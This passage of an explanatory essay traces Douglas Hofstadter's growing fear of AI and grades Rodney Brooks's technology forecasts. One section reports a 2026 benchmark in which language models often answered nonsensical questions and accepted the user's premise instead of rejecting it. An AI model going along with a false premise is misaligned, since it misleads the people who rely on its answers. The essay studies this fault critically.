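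But Mitchell also quotes Hofstadter on a different fear. Google had embraced Kurzweil and his vision of the singularity. Hofstadter strongly doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, yet he worried that people would notice nothing until computers were suddenly smarter than they were. "We will be relics", he said, and he did not want this to happen to his children. This fear of being displaced depends on how capable machines become, whereas his fear about Chopin depends on how little machinery they need. The two are connected because a simpler machine would also come sooner. Still, a machine could displace people without making the human mind look shallow if it were as complicated as a brain. EMI had made the mind look shallow to Hofstadter, although it displaced no one.

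Mitchell thought the engineers looked mystified, even embarrassed. The prospect that frightened Hofstadter was already familiar to them, and several expected human-level AI within thirty years. Hofstadter said he found it bewildering that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously" to create such machines. In 2014 he still doubted the early dates predicted for them, but this no longer reassured him.

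### His car and her car

In public, Hofstadter went on criticizing what machines could do. He had once spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, and in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (Hofstadter, 2018) he tested Google's program on several languages. One test was a short remark about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. English "his" and "her" show who the owner is, but French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "sa voiture" can mean either his car or her car. Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture" and made the same mistake with the towels, which erased the contrast between husband and wife. It also translated "hers", meaning her one library, as the plural "les siennes". A human translator who pictured the couple would add "à lui" and "à elle" to show which car was whose.

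Hofstadter concluded that the program related words only to other words, with no ideas behind them. He thought people credited it with understanding because of the "Eliza effect", named after a 1960s program that posed as a psychotherapist by manipulating users' phrases. When a friend asked whether the program would translate perfectly if its database were a million or a billion times larger, Hofstadter thought not, because understanding requires ideas and more text would not supply them. He repeated that machines could in principle think, be funny and translate jokes, but he believed this was "extremely far away" and admitted that he fervently hoped so.

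Hofstadter's French test was a good way to find out whether Google Translate understood what it translated. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) remarked that he was criticizing the program for not translating as well as he did. That would be an unfair standard for a tool that gives travellers the gist of a menu, but he was asking about the program's understanding.

His diagnosis was plausible for the program he tested, but his expectation about larger databases now looks wrong. Language models trained on far more text now translate the remark and preserve the contrast. They also differ from the Google Translate of 2018 in design and training, so they do not strictly refute his answer to his friend, who had asked only about the size of the database. But they still learn mostly from text, so either a machine can get ideas from text after all, or it can translate well without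 them. Hofstadter had reason to dislike both conclusions, because each suggests that a skill he regarded as profoundly human requires less than he thought.

### What do fried eggs eat for breakfast?

In 2022 Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put absurd questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He reported the results in his *Economist* article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. It dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second crossing of Egypt to October 2016, and Egypt's second crossing of the bridge to a year later. Other answers were that President Obama did not have a prime number of friends because he was not a prime number, and that the Andromeda galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts if a grain of salt were dropped on it.

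Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought there were no concepts behind its fluent prose, and that most people never noticed this because they asked questions whose answers were already in published text.

The LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* challenged this by showing that GPT-3 could often pick out nonsensical questions if the user told it to answer them with "yo be real". One reader compared the GPT-3 of Hofstadter's article to a student who bluffs through an exam because the teacher seems to expect an answer. Another comment added that if all the questions came in one session, each silly answer would make another more likely.

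But other readers found GPT-3 unreliable even with the new instruction. One asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real", though the question was sensible and GPT-3 probably couldn't answer it. Another reader got better results from the same questions by having GPT-3 produce twenty answers each time and keep the best.

One reader defended Hofstadter with an argument about probability. Nonsensical questions are rare, so a model that meets one without warning has to overcome a strong expectation that the question makes sense. The reader guessed that the model would put the chance of nonsense at about 1 in 10,000 without a warning and about 1 in 3 with one. Suppose that it objects only when it is 80% sure, which means odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

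odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence.

With a warning, the odds start at 1 to 2, so the question has to provide evidence of strength 8. Without one, they start at 1 to 9,999, and the evidence needs a strength of about 40,000. A crude clue, such as the rarity of the words "transport Egypt", might be enough in the first case, but the second seems to require knowing how large Egypt is and what a bridge can carry. If this is right, the warning revealed much of the answer, and Hofstadter was right to ask his questions without one.

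Later models soon passed the test on his terms. A reader of the LessWrong post reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, handled all the questions without a warning. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the same of GPT-4 on the few questions tried. One of Hofstadter and Bender's questions, which asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, had an answer. A reader recalled that an asylum seeker had walked through the tunnel beneath it in about eleven hours.

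Models have had more trouble with subtler nonsense. In 2026, Arena, which compares AI models, published results for 100 meaningless questions built from real terms in fields such as law, medicine and physics. Across 88 model configurations, the share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers and agreed only about 80% of the time, so small differences in score mean little. Models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before late 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*.

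Hofstadter had therefore found a real fault that lasted for years, but he probably misjudged its cause. Arena found that models often did worse when they spent longer reasoning, and suggested that training teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive without checking whether it makes sense. GPT-5.4 has broad knowledge of law and physics, yet it rejected barely half as many questions as the best model. A tendency to accept the user's premise explains that difference better than a lack of concepts does.

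Hofstadter was more cautious about the future than about GPT-3. He accepted that networks that could also see, hear and act in the world might eventually form flexible concepts and recognize absurd questions. He thought consciousness would further require a system to know itself as well as people know themselves, his old idea of a strange loop. He put this at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

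### "Some of your most core beliefs"

A year later Hofstadter described his fear in a podcast interview, posted on 29 June 2023. He said he had formed his idea of computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the attempt to make rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected it to take hundreds of years. Then machines reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, at an accelerating pace. He listed chess, Go, translation, answers to difficult questions and even poetry. He said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

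The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that the design of the new systems surprised him too. They are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers only from input to output. Brains, by contrast, have many connections that lead back to earlier stages, and Hofstadter's theory of the self depends on a loop. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a one-way network. It still made no sense to him, which he said just showed that he was naive.

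He was right about how a language model chooses each word, but producing a whole answer does involve a loop. The model makes one pass through its layers to choose a word, adds the word to the text, and then makes another pass over the longer text, much as a person can think by writing notes and rereading them. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as leading models have done since late 2024, depend heavily on this loop. But a strange loop would also require the model to represent itself and let that representation affect what it does.

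Hofstadter also said the new systems made him feel that the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. Years before, he had written that he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything with a far simpler design than a brain, though he had never objected to silicon as the material. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but engineers can describe its basic design in a few pages, and a one-way network seemed to him too simple to think. He thought the fear that Mitchell had described in 2014 had started to come true.

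When people asked Hofstadter how soon machines would eclipse humanity, he said that part of him answered five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He had given up his old expectation of hundreds of years without settling on a new one. The old timetable had mattered to him because it meant his children were safe, and he could no longer tell himself that they were.

Hofstadter thought it uncertain but "certainly conceivable" that machines would destroy humanity. If they didn't, he expected people to live beside something as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. He said this change "might be okay" if it took hundreds of years, but that it was happening within a few. In 2007 he had attacked Kurzweil's future as repugnant in itself, but by 2023 he objected partly to how fast it was coming. He even said that humanity's eclipse almost seemed deserved, because people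 forget things, confuse them and contradict themselves.

The interviewer asked whether anything in history had terrified clever people in the same way, and Hofstadter immediately answered "Fire". He drew a lesson of caution from the comparison, but thought people might already have set the forest alight. He said he thought about AI practically every day and had not felt so depressed for a very long time.

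### Fluent fakes

The interview startled David Brooks (not Rodney Brooks), a *New York Times* columnist. In *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, published on 13 July 2023, he recalled how happy the 2018 essay on Google Translate had made him. He called Hofstadter, who told him that ChatGPT was doing things he would never have imagined and was "scaring the daylights out of me".

Hofstadter's reason came from his long-held theory that to think is to find the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. He said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time. When Deep Blue won at chess, he had concluded that chess did not require thought. He could not easily say the same about analogy, because he had spent his career arguing that thought consists of analogy. He therefore had to accept either that the machines were beginning to think or that his account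 of thinking was wrong.

The columnist objected that chatbots depend on thinking that people have already done and put into words. The same problem applied to EMI, which built its mazurkas from pieces of Chopin. The objection is reasonable for any single clever answer, because somebody may have written something similar, but it is less convincing when a model finds the point of a situation that a user has just made up. The columnist still saw the machines as tools, but said he held that view much less fervently than he had a week before.

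Hofstadter also told him that consciousness comes in degrees, from a bee to a dog to an infant to an adult, and that all thinking involves some consciousness. He thought people would soon find it hard to call such machines totally unconscious.

Yet he wrote about chatbots with contempt in *The Atlantic* that summer. In *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*, Hofstadter (2023) was dismayed that an academic institution would encourage people to use them. In another essay he called GPT-4's account, written in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* "a travesty from top to bottom". In a passage that Mill (2023) reproduces in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, he found such systems "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. He argued that trusting systems with no experience of the world outside text would undermine the truth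 on which society depends.

A flood of fakes is dangerous because people overestimate how reliable machines are, whereas Hofstadter's fear of being eclipsed concerns machines that really are more capable than people. Both could happen, at different times or in different kinds of work. But machines don't have to improve to produce a flood of fakes, so he could worry about it even if he had been wrong about the singularity.

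Hofstadter began *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, in The Atlantic, by calling the singularity the scariest aspect of AI, then turned to a quieter loss that translation programs could cause. In Hangzhou in 2018, members of an AI club had asked him to record something in Chinese for absent members, and he had struggled through three minutes. Watching the video years later, he was proud of the insecure but determined person he saw. He wrote that a translation program could have turned his English into perfect Chinese in his own voice, but the absent members would have learned much less about him. He compared instant fluency to reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter.

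Hofstadter thought it quite likely that people would stop learning foreign languages, because they tend to take the easiest path. They would gradually give up, for convenience, a part of their lives that he valued enormously, and most might be glad to. This could happen without machines wanting or seizing anything. In the five years since his essay on Google Translate, his main worry about machine translation had changed from its failures to its success.

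### From 2493 to 2033

In June 2025 Horgan asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still scared him. Hofstadter said it did, as did the rest of today's AI and its apparently unstoppable momentum. He compared humanity to a driver who meets thick fog and presses the accelerator for fun. He called the singularity "very possible", though he was not sure and could not give a time frame. He said humanity might design its own evolutionary successors and end up like cockroaches or amoebas.

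Hofstadter measured the change in his views by the title of his 1993 essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", which looked 500 years ahead. A few years after writing it he changed the year to 2093, about a century away, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it again, to 2033, eight years away.

Hofstadter therefore cut most of the 500 years from his title in the 1990s, long before language models. The titles show how near a date he was prepared to imagine, but they are not forecasts. He seems to have gone back and forth between expecting a distant singularity and fearing a nearer one. In 2007, about a decade after changing the year in the title to 2093, he guessed that Kurzweil's future was centuries away. By 2025 he could imagine a singularity within the decade.

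### The letter about conscious chatbots

Also in 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published a letter from Hofstadter in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. Hofstadter was replying to a reader who believed that conversations with chatbots had revealed a conscious being. He wrote that he had received dozens of similar emails in the past year or two, all treating recursion as a kind of holy grail. He said they were full of supposed equations, such as one in which trust multiplied by recognition equals alignment, and asked what multiplying trust by recognition could possibly mean.

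Hofstadter thought the chatbots' statements about their awakening read like science fiction about conscious robots, and he pointed out that the models had absorbed thousands of such stories. He thought the reader had fallen for the Eliza effect. He wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy, curiosity, humour and the fear of death. To show what he would accept as evidence that a program was conscious, he attached an old piece he had written, based on a passage in his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*.

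A person can reject these claims and still be afraid of AI, because a machine does not need an inner life to outdo people. Deep Blue had none when it beat Kasparov. A system that designs better computers, persuades voters, or does most people's jobs more cheaply will have the same effects whether or not it feels anything. If machines without an inner life replaced people, Hofstadter would have even more reason for grief. His 1993 essay was about whether humanity's successors would count as "us". By the standard in his letter, successors that had never suffered or laughed would not count.

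The letter is harder to reconcile with what he told the columnist in 2023, that AI was now doing the kind of thinking he cared about and that thinking brings some consciousness with it. In the letter, he wrote that nothing in the chatbots' text resembled genuine thinking. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been judging only the emails, which were poor examples. He had also been inconsistent within July 2023, when he wrote in *The Atlantic* that translation machines "have no inner life of their own". His fear does not depend on whether language models think, and he does not seem to have settled that question.

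His point about science fiction is sound. A model trained on thousands of stories about robots waking up can produce another, so a claim in its output to be awake is very weak evidence that it is, and for the same reason no evidence that it isn't. But Hofstadter went further and wrote that "the glibness is the giveaway". He had once trusted his ear in the same way about Chopin, until a mazurka by EMI sounded enough like Chopin to trouble him deeply. Future models may write about themselves without the glibness, and he would then need another way to tell whether they are awake.

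### Did intelligence need a strange loop?

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, published on 1 September 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* went wrong about self-reference. Aaronson (2026) recalls that many young readers of the book, himself included, came away believing that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. He argues that engineers have since built systems that outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that anyone can clearly judge, without building self-reference into the networks, the computers or the training. In his account, the models can discuss themselves, and even Gödel's theorem, because they learned to discuss almost everything.

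Aaronson compared this to the history of computers. Nobody had to add a special ability to run programs that take their own code as input, because any computer that can run every possible program can also run programs about programs. He wrote that the idea that convincing conversation requires explicit self-reference deserves a grand funeral, beside geocentrism and phlogiston. He thinks AI has instead vindicated the old idea that intelligence is largely prediction, and that predicting well means finding a short description of the data.

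Aaronson anticipated the reply that Hofstadter never said a strange loop had to be built in, and that one could emerge, as it does in a brain, where no single neuron refers to itself. He doubted that anyone who had not grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. He conceded that consciousness remains mysterious and that Hofstadter could still be right about its connection to self-reference. A reader, Alexis Hunt, added that models may be able to examine their own reasoning to some extent, though it is hard to tell real introspection from plausible invention.

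Aaronson's argument is strong against the belief Aaronson took from the book, but Hofstadter's own theory treated the self and intelligence separately. Hofstadter used strange loops mainly to explain the "I", and he explained intelligence in terms of analogy-making and fluid concepts that emerge from many small, rigid operations. Language models fit this account of intelligence surprisingly well. Each step in the network is simple arithmetic and nobody wrote in a concept of sour grapes, yet the model can recognize a case of it. The theory also led Hofstadter to expect that this would take centuries and a far more brain-like design. He had relied on this mistaken expectation when he judged the singularity to be far off.

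The success of language models does not show whether Hofstadter was right about the "I". If a system can converse intelligently without a strange loop, intelligent conversation does not prove that one exists, which supports the scepticism in his letter. If a strange loop does emerge in such systems, his theory implies that they have some kind of self, and the readers who sent him excited emails may be premature rather than simply mistaken. Researchers would have to look inside the models to find out, because the models can produce the same words in either case.

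### The five claims in 2025

| Claim | Hofstadter by 2008 | Hofstadter by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines are possible | Yes | Yes |
| They will come soon | Probably not for centuries, though he distrusted his own guess | Perhaps within years, though he gives no date |
| They will improve themselves rapidly | No settled view | A runaway explosion is "very possible" |
| The outcome would be good or bad | Bad, the end of human life as he knew it | Bad, with extinction conceivable |
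| People could keep control | Hardly discussed | The momentum of AI seems unstoppable |

Hofstadter changed his mind most clearly about how soon machines could equal people. He had always thought they could and had long disliked the prospect, so he became frightened mainly because he stopped believing that the human mind was too complicated for anyone to match soon. EMI and Deep Blue had weakened that belief by 2014, and language models then did what he regarded as the central work of a mind.

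Hofstadter's view of self-improvement changed less than it might appear from the table. He had never rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, and by July 2023 he was calling it the scariest aspect of AI. He gave no new argument that machines would redesign themselves rapidly. He seems to have inferred it from how fast AI was already improving, although people were doing most of the work of improving it at the time.

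In 2023 Hofstadter raised a new possibility, that machines would drive humans extinct. He did not say how, and he spoke much more about people becoming insignificant.

Hofstadter has said least about whether people could control a superhuman machine once they had built it. His remarks about fog and forest fires concern a different question, whether people can stop developing AI. His July 2023 essay on languages, his interview with Horgan and the letter that Marcus published don't show whether he signed either of two public statements about these dangers. The Center for AI Safety published the first in May 2023, with hundreds of scientists among its signatories, and it called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Future of Life Institute published the second in October 2025, and it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement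 that it would be safe and strong public support for it. When Hofstadter compared AI to fire in 2023, he recommended caution but said he saw no way of going back.

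## How Brooks's forecasts since 2018 have fared

Hofstadter has never given a date for the singularity, even when it frightened him, but Rodney Brooks has put dates on dozens of less dramatic events and grades his own forecasts in public every year. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He complained that pundits make wild predictions about AI without taking responsibility for them, and he wanted readers to be able to hold him accountable for his own.

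### How the scoring works

Brooks labels each prediction with one or more dates. "No Earlier Than" (NET) 2028 means something will not happen before 2028, and "BY 2028" means it will happen by that year. "Not In My Lifetime" means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together give a window.

To choose a date, Brooks asked how much of the technology already existed. He thought electric cars were fairly easy, because engineers could reuse a century of work on brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. He thought the hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through tubes in sealed capsules, was very hard, because engineers would have to invent nearly all of it. If nobody had demonstrated a technology in a laboratory, he put it a long way off, even if the physics allowed it. He then added time for people to adopt the technology. He admitted that even this method would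 have made him too optimistic about how soon the Internet would switch to a new address system.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks explained how he marks his forecasts (Brooks, 2021). He colors a "no earlier than" (NET) date green, for correct, if the event has not happened before that year. He colors a date red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

Slow progress therefore confirms every NET prediction, even if the event never happens. In 2018, someone who knew nothing about robots could have written "NET 2050" beside every new kind of robot and would have a nearly perfect score so far. Eight of the fourteen predictions in Brooks's robotics and AI table have no latest date, so only unexpectedly fast progress could prove them wrong. In the table on cars, he predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021.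 None did, and he called himself "technically correct". But he had expected driverless cars to reach the freeways by using such lanes, and nobody seemed to be working on them.

The same thing happened in July 2026, when Brooks retired the long tables. He explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that few dates were coming due and that many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected. He settled seven more predictions early, and progress had been slow on all seven. Six had NET dates, and he counted them as right. The seventh had a BY date and predicted that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. He conceded that he had been too optimistic. He now has 19 predictions left, none due before 2030, and will report on each when its date arrives. One is that nobody will found a permanent settlement on Mars before 2036. He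 expects to mark it correct, and now doubts there will be one before 2050.

The scores are still informative because other people were forecasting much earlier dates. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. His record shows that he was seldom too pessimistic about machines in the physical world, but it doesn't show that his dates were close.

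### Eight predictions about AI and robots

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts to report that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | No comment | Deep learning became far more important, as the basis of language models |
| AI has a new "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right, with some luck | Language models took off in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning |
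| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Chatbots converse fluently and can save notes about a user, but do not keep learning as a person does |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open, with very slow progress | Suction grippers have improved much more than hands with fingers |
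| A robot can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet | Some robots find their way around a house well but cannot manage a step |
| A robot can help elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called early | No robot reliably does even one of the tasks |
| A robot can carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Right, called early | People still load and unload delivery robots |
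| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open | No robot comes close overall, though language models far surpass dogs at reasoning |

The account of the robots in the last column is mostly Brooks's own. He is an expert, but he also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust AI sells wheeled robots to warehouses and factories, where makers of humanoid robots hope to sell theirs. Several of those makers agree with him, however, and told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that people were expecting too much of humanoids too soon.

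Brooks also treats some of his NET ("no earlier than") dates as if they were his best guesses. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for home robots going on sale were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. By his own rules, a delay would make those predictions correct, so he evidently meant that he had expected the robots around those dates and no longer did.

### Did Brooks foresee language models?

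In January 2026 Brooks asked himself whether he had foreseen large language models, and answered "No and yes". He had predicted that AI's next big thing would emerge no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already published papers about it. *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced the transformer, the network design that language models depend on, in June 2017, six months before his prediction. But he had no idea that the big thing would be language models, and he called himself lucky with the date.

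Brooks deserves some credit for expecting the idea to be in print already. But he did not describe it, and he allowed five years for it to arrive in a field where people are always announcing big things. He also specified something beyond deep learning. Language models are deep networks, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard, so the prediction as he worded it in 2018 has not yet come true.

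His comments along the way give a better picture of what he expected. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3 among "overhyped stupidities". A year later he judged that AI was "still back in phlogiston land", according to New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022). Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, so he meant that AI researchers still lacked the right concepts. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A year after that he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", as Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. Nearly three years later, it has not come.

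Brooks made a more important mistake in a remark below the 2018 table. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things people can do, and that there would be only "point solutions" for a very long time. A point solution is a machine for one job, such as Deep Blue or the Roomba. A single language model can translate a poem, correct a program and explain a joke, so he was wrong about intellectual work within about five years. He has been right about robots so far, since most of them still do one job. He also guessed that researchers were less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, though he admitted he had made up the figure.

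### Driverless cars and the people who help them

In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose freely where to get in and out, even in part of one city. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this", but he did not accept that it proved him wrong. That month he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases in which a company seems to have delivered what everyone expected but people still do some of the work out of sight. When a Waymo car cannot handle a situation, it can call on someone at a remote centre, who looks at its camera images and tells it what to do.

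The remote staff affect what Brooks was trying to forecast, although citing them may look like an excuse. Companies hoped to make taxis much cheaper by getting rid of drivers, and they save less if they have to pay other people to rescue the cars. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars still depended on help. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. On an ordinary day, though, a passenger sees a car that drives itself, and someone who judges by that would conclude that Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic.

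An earlier prediction depends on the same question. Brooks predicted that no major city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2022 (his later tables say 2021). Waymo opened one to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020, but Brooks refused to count it because remote staff were overseeing the cars.

He has been right about how slowly these services would spread, whichever definition one uses. He predicted they would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote staff and still expected to be right. Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of the year, so it would have to add forty in 2027 to reach fifty. In May it had pulled its cars back from freeways after several safety incidents. General Motors had shut down Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, in December 2024, after nearly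 a decade and $10 billion of development.

Brooks's other mistaken forecasts about cars have usually been too optimistic. His prediction that electric cars would not make up 30% of US sales before 2027 offended some people in 2018, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but in July 2026 he knew of no city seriously considering it, except perhaps Singapore.

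### Why robots have been slower still

Brooks has a rule of thumb that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each further nine, as in 99.99%, takes another ten years. By July 2026 nobody had demonstrated the home robot in his 2018 table, so by this rule it could not be cheap and dependable before the second half of 2036. The table allows an affordable one as early as 2035.

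His explanation goes back to his old argument that a robot must experience the world through its body. Companies train humanoid robots largely on recordings of people's movements, a method that Brooks thinks leaves out most of the forces and inertia a body has to deal with. A robot that helps a frail person out of the bath must sense the person's weight shifting and give way or push back by the right amount. He also thinks walking humanoids are dangerous to stand near. They keep their balance by rapidly pumping energy into their limbs, and if that fails, a heavy machine falls with all that energy in it. An emergency switch that cuts the power could also make the robot fall. A lighter robot would do less damage, but it could not hold up an elderly person.

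Brooks used to make the optimistic case for humanoid robots himself. He started building them at MIT in 1992, and he has published a slide from his 1998 talks that he says is much the same sales pitch as today's. The head of one humanoid company has forecast that its robots will be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks replied that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

Vedder takes the opposite view in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, arguing that robot learning will develop as language models did. Vedder expects companies to train large models to imitate people first, then improve them through trial and error in simulation. If this works, Brooks's forecasts about hands and homes could fail as quickly as his remark about point solutions did. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks pointed out that people had already put an enormous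 amount of text online before anyone trained a language model on it, but robot companies have to pay people to perform tasks and record them. This difference favours his view because it makes the data slow and expensive to collect, though a company with billions of dollars can buy a great deal of it.

### Coders and scientists

In January 2025 Brooks listed several changes that he said people were "not on the verge of". Two of them were replacing human drivers worldwide and replacing people with humanoid robots in physical jobs, and he has been right about both. But he also said that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists.

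Taken literally, these statements are still true. Companies employ programmers, universities employ scientists, and Brooks had allowed that their tasks might change. He could also point to earlier failed forecasts of this kind. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would be better within five years. Nine years later, Brooks wrote, hospitals needed more radiologists than ever.

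His reasons have fared much worse than his conclusion. He thought that a language model was often "essentially looking up the question in the weights", the numbers it learned in training, and perhaps merging answers that people had already written. He mocked the belief that such a system could program as well as a person as magical thinking. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and it had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It could not have looked up those proofs, because nobody had written them, though it may have combined known methods, as mathematicians also do.

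Brooks has revised his opinion of AI for programming. He first used ChatGPT for help adapting a program to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions for using functions that had convincing names but did not exist. In January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had evolved rapidly and no longer caused such problems. He acknowledged real progress, but in a "narrow use field".

Coding is a small part of what people do, but it is a large part of AI research, so it matters for an intelligence explosion. An AI system could write code, plan experiments and work out the mathematics for its successor without being able to climb a step or open an unfamiliar door. Brooks's most successful forecasts are therefore weak evidence against rapid self-improvement. They are better evidence against an early takeover, because machines without capable hands would still need people to build their power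 stations and chip factories.

This gap between physical and intellectual tasks fits Moravec's paradox, named after Brooks's old friend Hans Moravec. Moravec observed that it is harder to give machines abilities that people use without effort, such as walking across a cluttered room, than abilities that people find difficult, such as playing chess. Brooks cited the paradox in 2025 as a reason to doubt that language could give machines every kind of ability, though the paradox is consistent with machines soon becoming good at mathematics.

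He has also resisted the idea that change is speeding up. In August 2026 a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening the time a technology takes to spread from 50 years to perhaps 10. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all his historical examples. But in 2018 he had expected conversational agents to spread quickly, because many homes already had smart speakers that could run them. Chatbots did spread very quickly, because people already had the phones and computers to use them. It makes sense to start with a long estimate based on the history of other technologies, then shorten it if the evidence supports doing so.

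### Five forecasts for the decade to 2036

Brooks prepared for the end of the long tables by making five new forecasts in March 2025. He repeated them the next month on his blog, where Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, gave them no separate dates. They describe what he thinks will be true of five fields by 1 January 2036:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly, for research on materials and physics, and will not be general-purpose machines.
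- Waymo and Amazon's company Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.
- The dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless somebody invents new mechanical designs.
- Researchers will try artificial neurons far more elaborate than today's, whose basic design dates from 1960, but no clear winner will emerge.
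- Useful language models will be able to explain which data led to their outputs, and other mechanisms will keep them "boxed in".

These forecasts will be harder to score than the 2018 predictions because there is no agreed measure of "pathetic" or "boxed in". But the forecast about hands would clearly be wrong if a robot could button a child's coat as well as a parent can.

Brooks's forecast about language models concerns their reliability. He wants to stop them from inventing legal precedents, as they have done for several lawyers, which is a different problem from confining a superhuman machine, as Vinge imagined. Brooks did not forecast how capable they will be by 2036, although much of his disagreement with people who expect an intelligence explosion now depends on that.

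### Will neural networks run out of steam?

In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published on 8 November 2026, Brooks gave AI more credit than in most of his earlier writing. He wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, were having "tremendous success after success". But he warned that they might not keep solving new problems forever, and compared them with steam power.

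Brooks thinks today's learning methods may stop being the best answer to new problems, as steam power did around 1900, but he wrote that nobody knows when, or how far they can go first. People first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient engine made it possible to build factories away from fast rivers. Steam went on to power trains and ocean-going ships, and from 1884 turbines used it to generate electricity. But petrol engines worked better in cars, and steam was no use for aeroplanes. Power stations still depend on it.

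This softens his earlier view. In 2017 he called the success of deep learning an isolated event, and in 2021 he dismissed GPT-3. He used to say confidently what such methods could not do, and he now says their limits are unknown. But he still expects them to be replaced eventually. In 2018 a reader named Yann told him that deep learning was less like the steam engine than like heat engines in general, which outlived it. Brooks answered that the techniques were here to stay and that only the hype would move on. In May 2025 he wrote that something else would eventually replace the "era of big learning". He repeats that expectation in the comparison with steam, but gives no new date for human-level machines.

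This argument is also less reassuring than his older ones. Steam transformed the world for almost two centuries before it ran out of new uses, and the engines that replaced it in cars and aeroplanes could do things it could not. If neural networks continue to advance for even a small part of that time, they might surpass people before anyone needs a new method. Brooks expects a new method to take decades of work, as steam and neural networks did. But people developed those technologies without the help of AI, which is already doing some of the work on its own successors.

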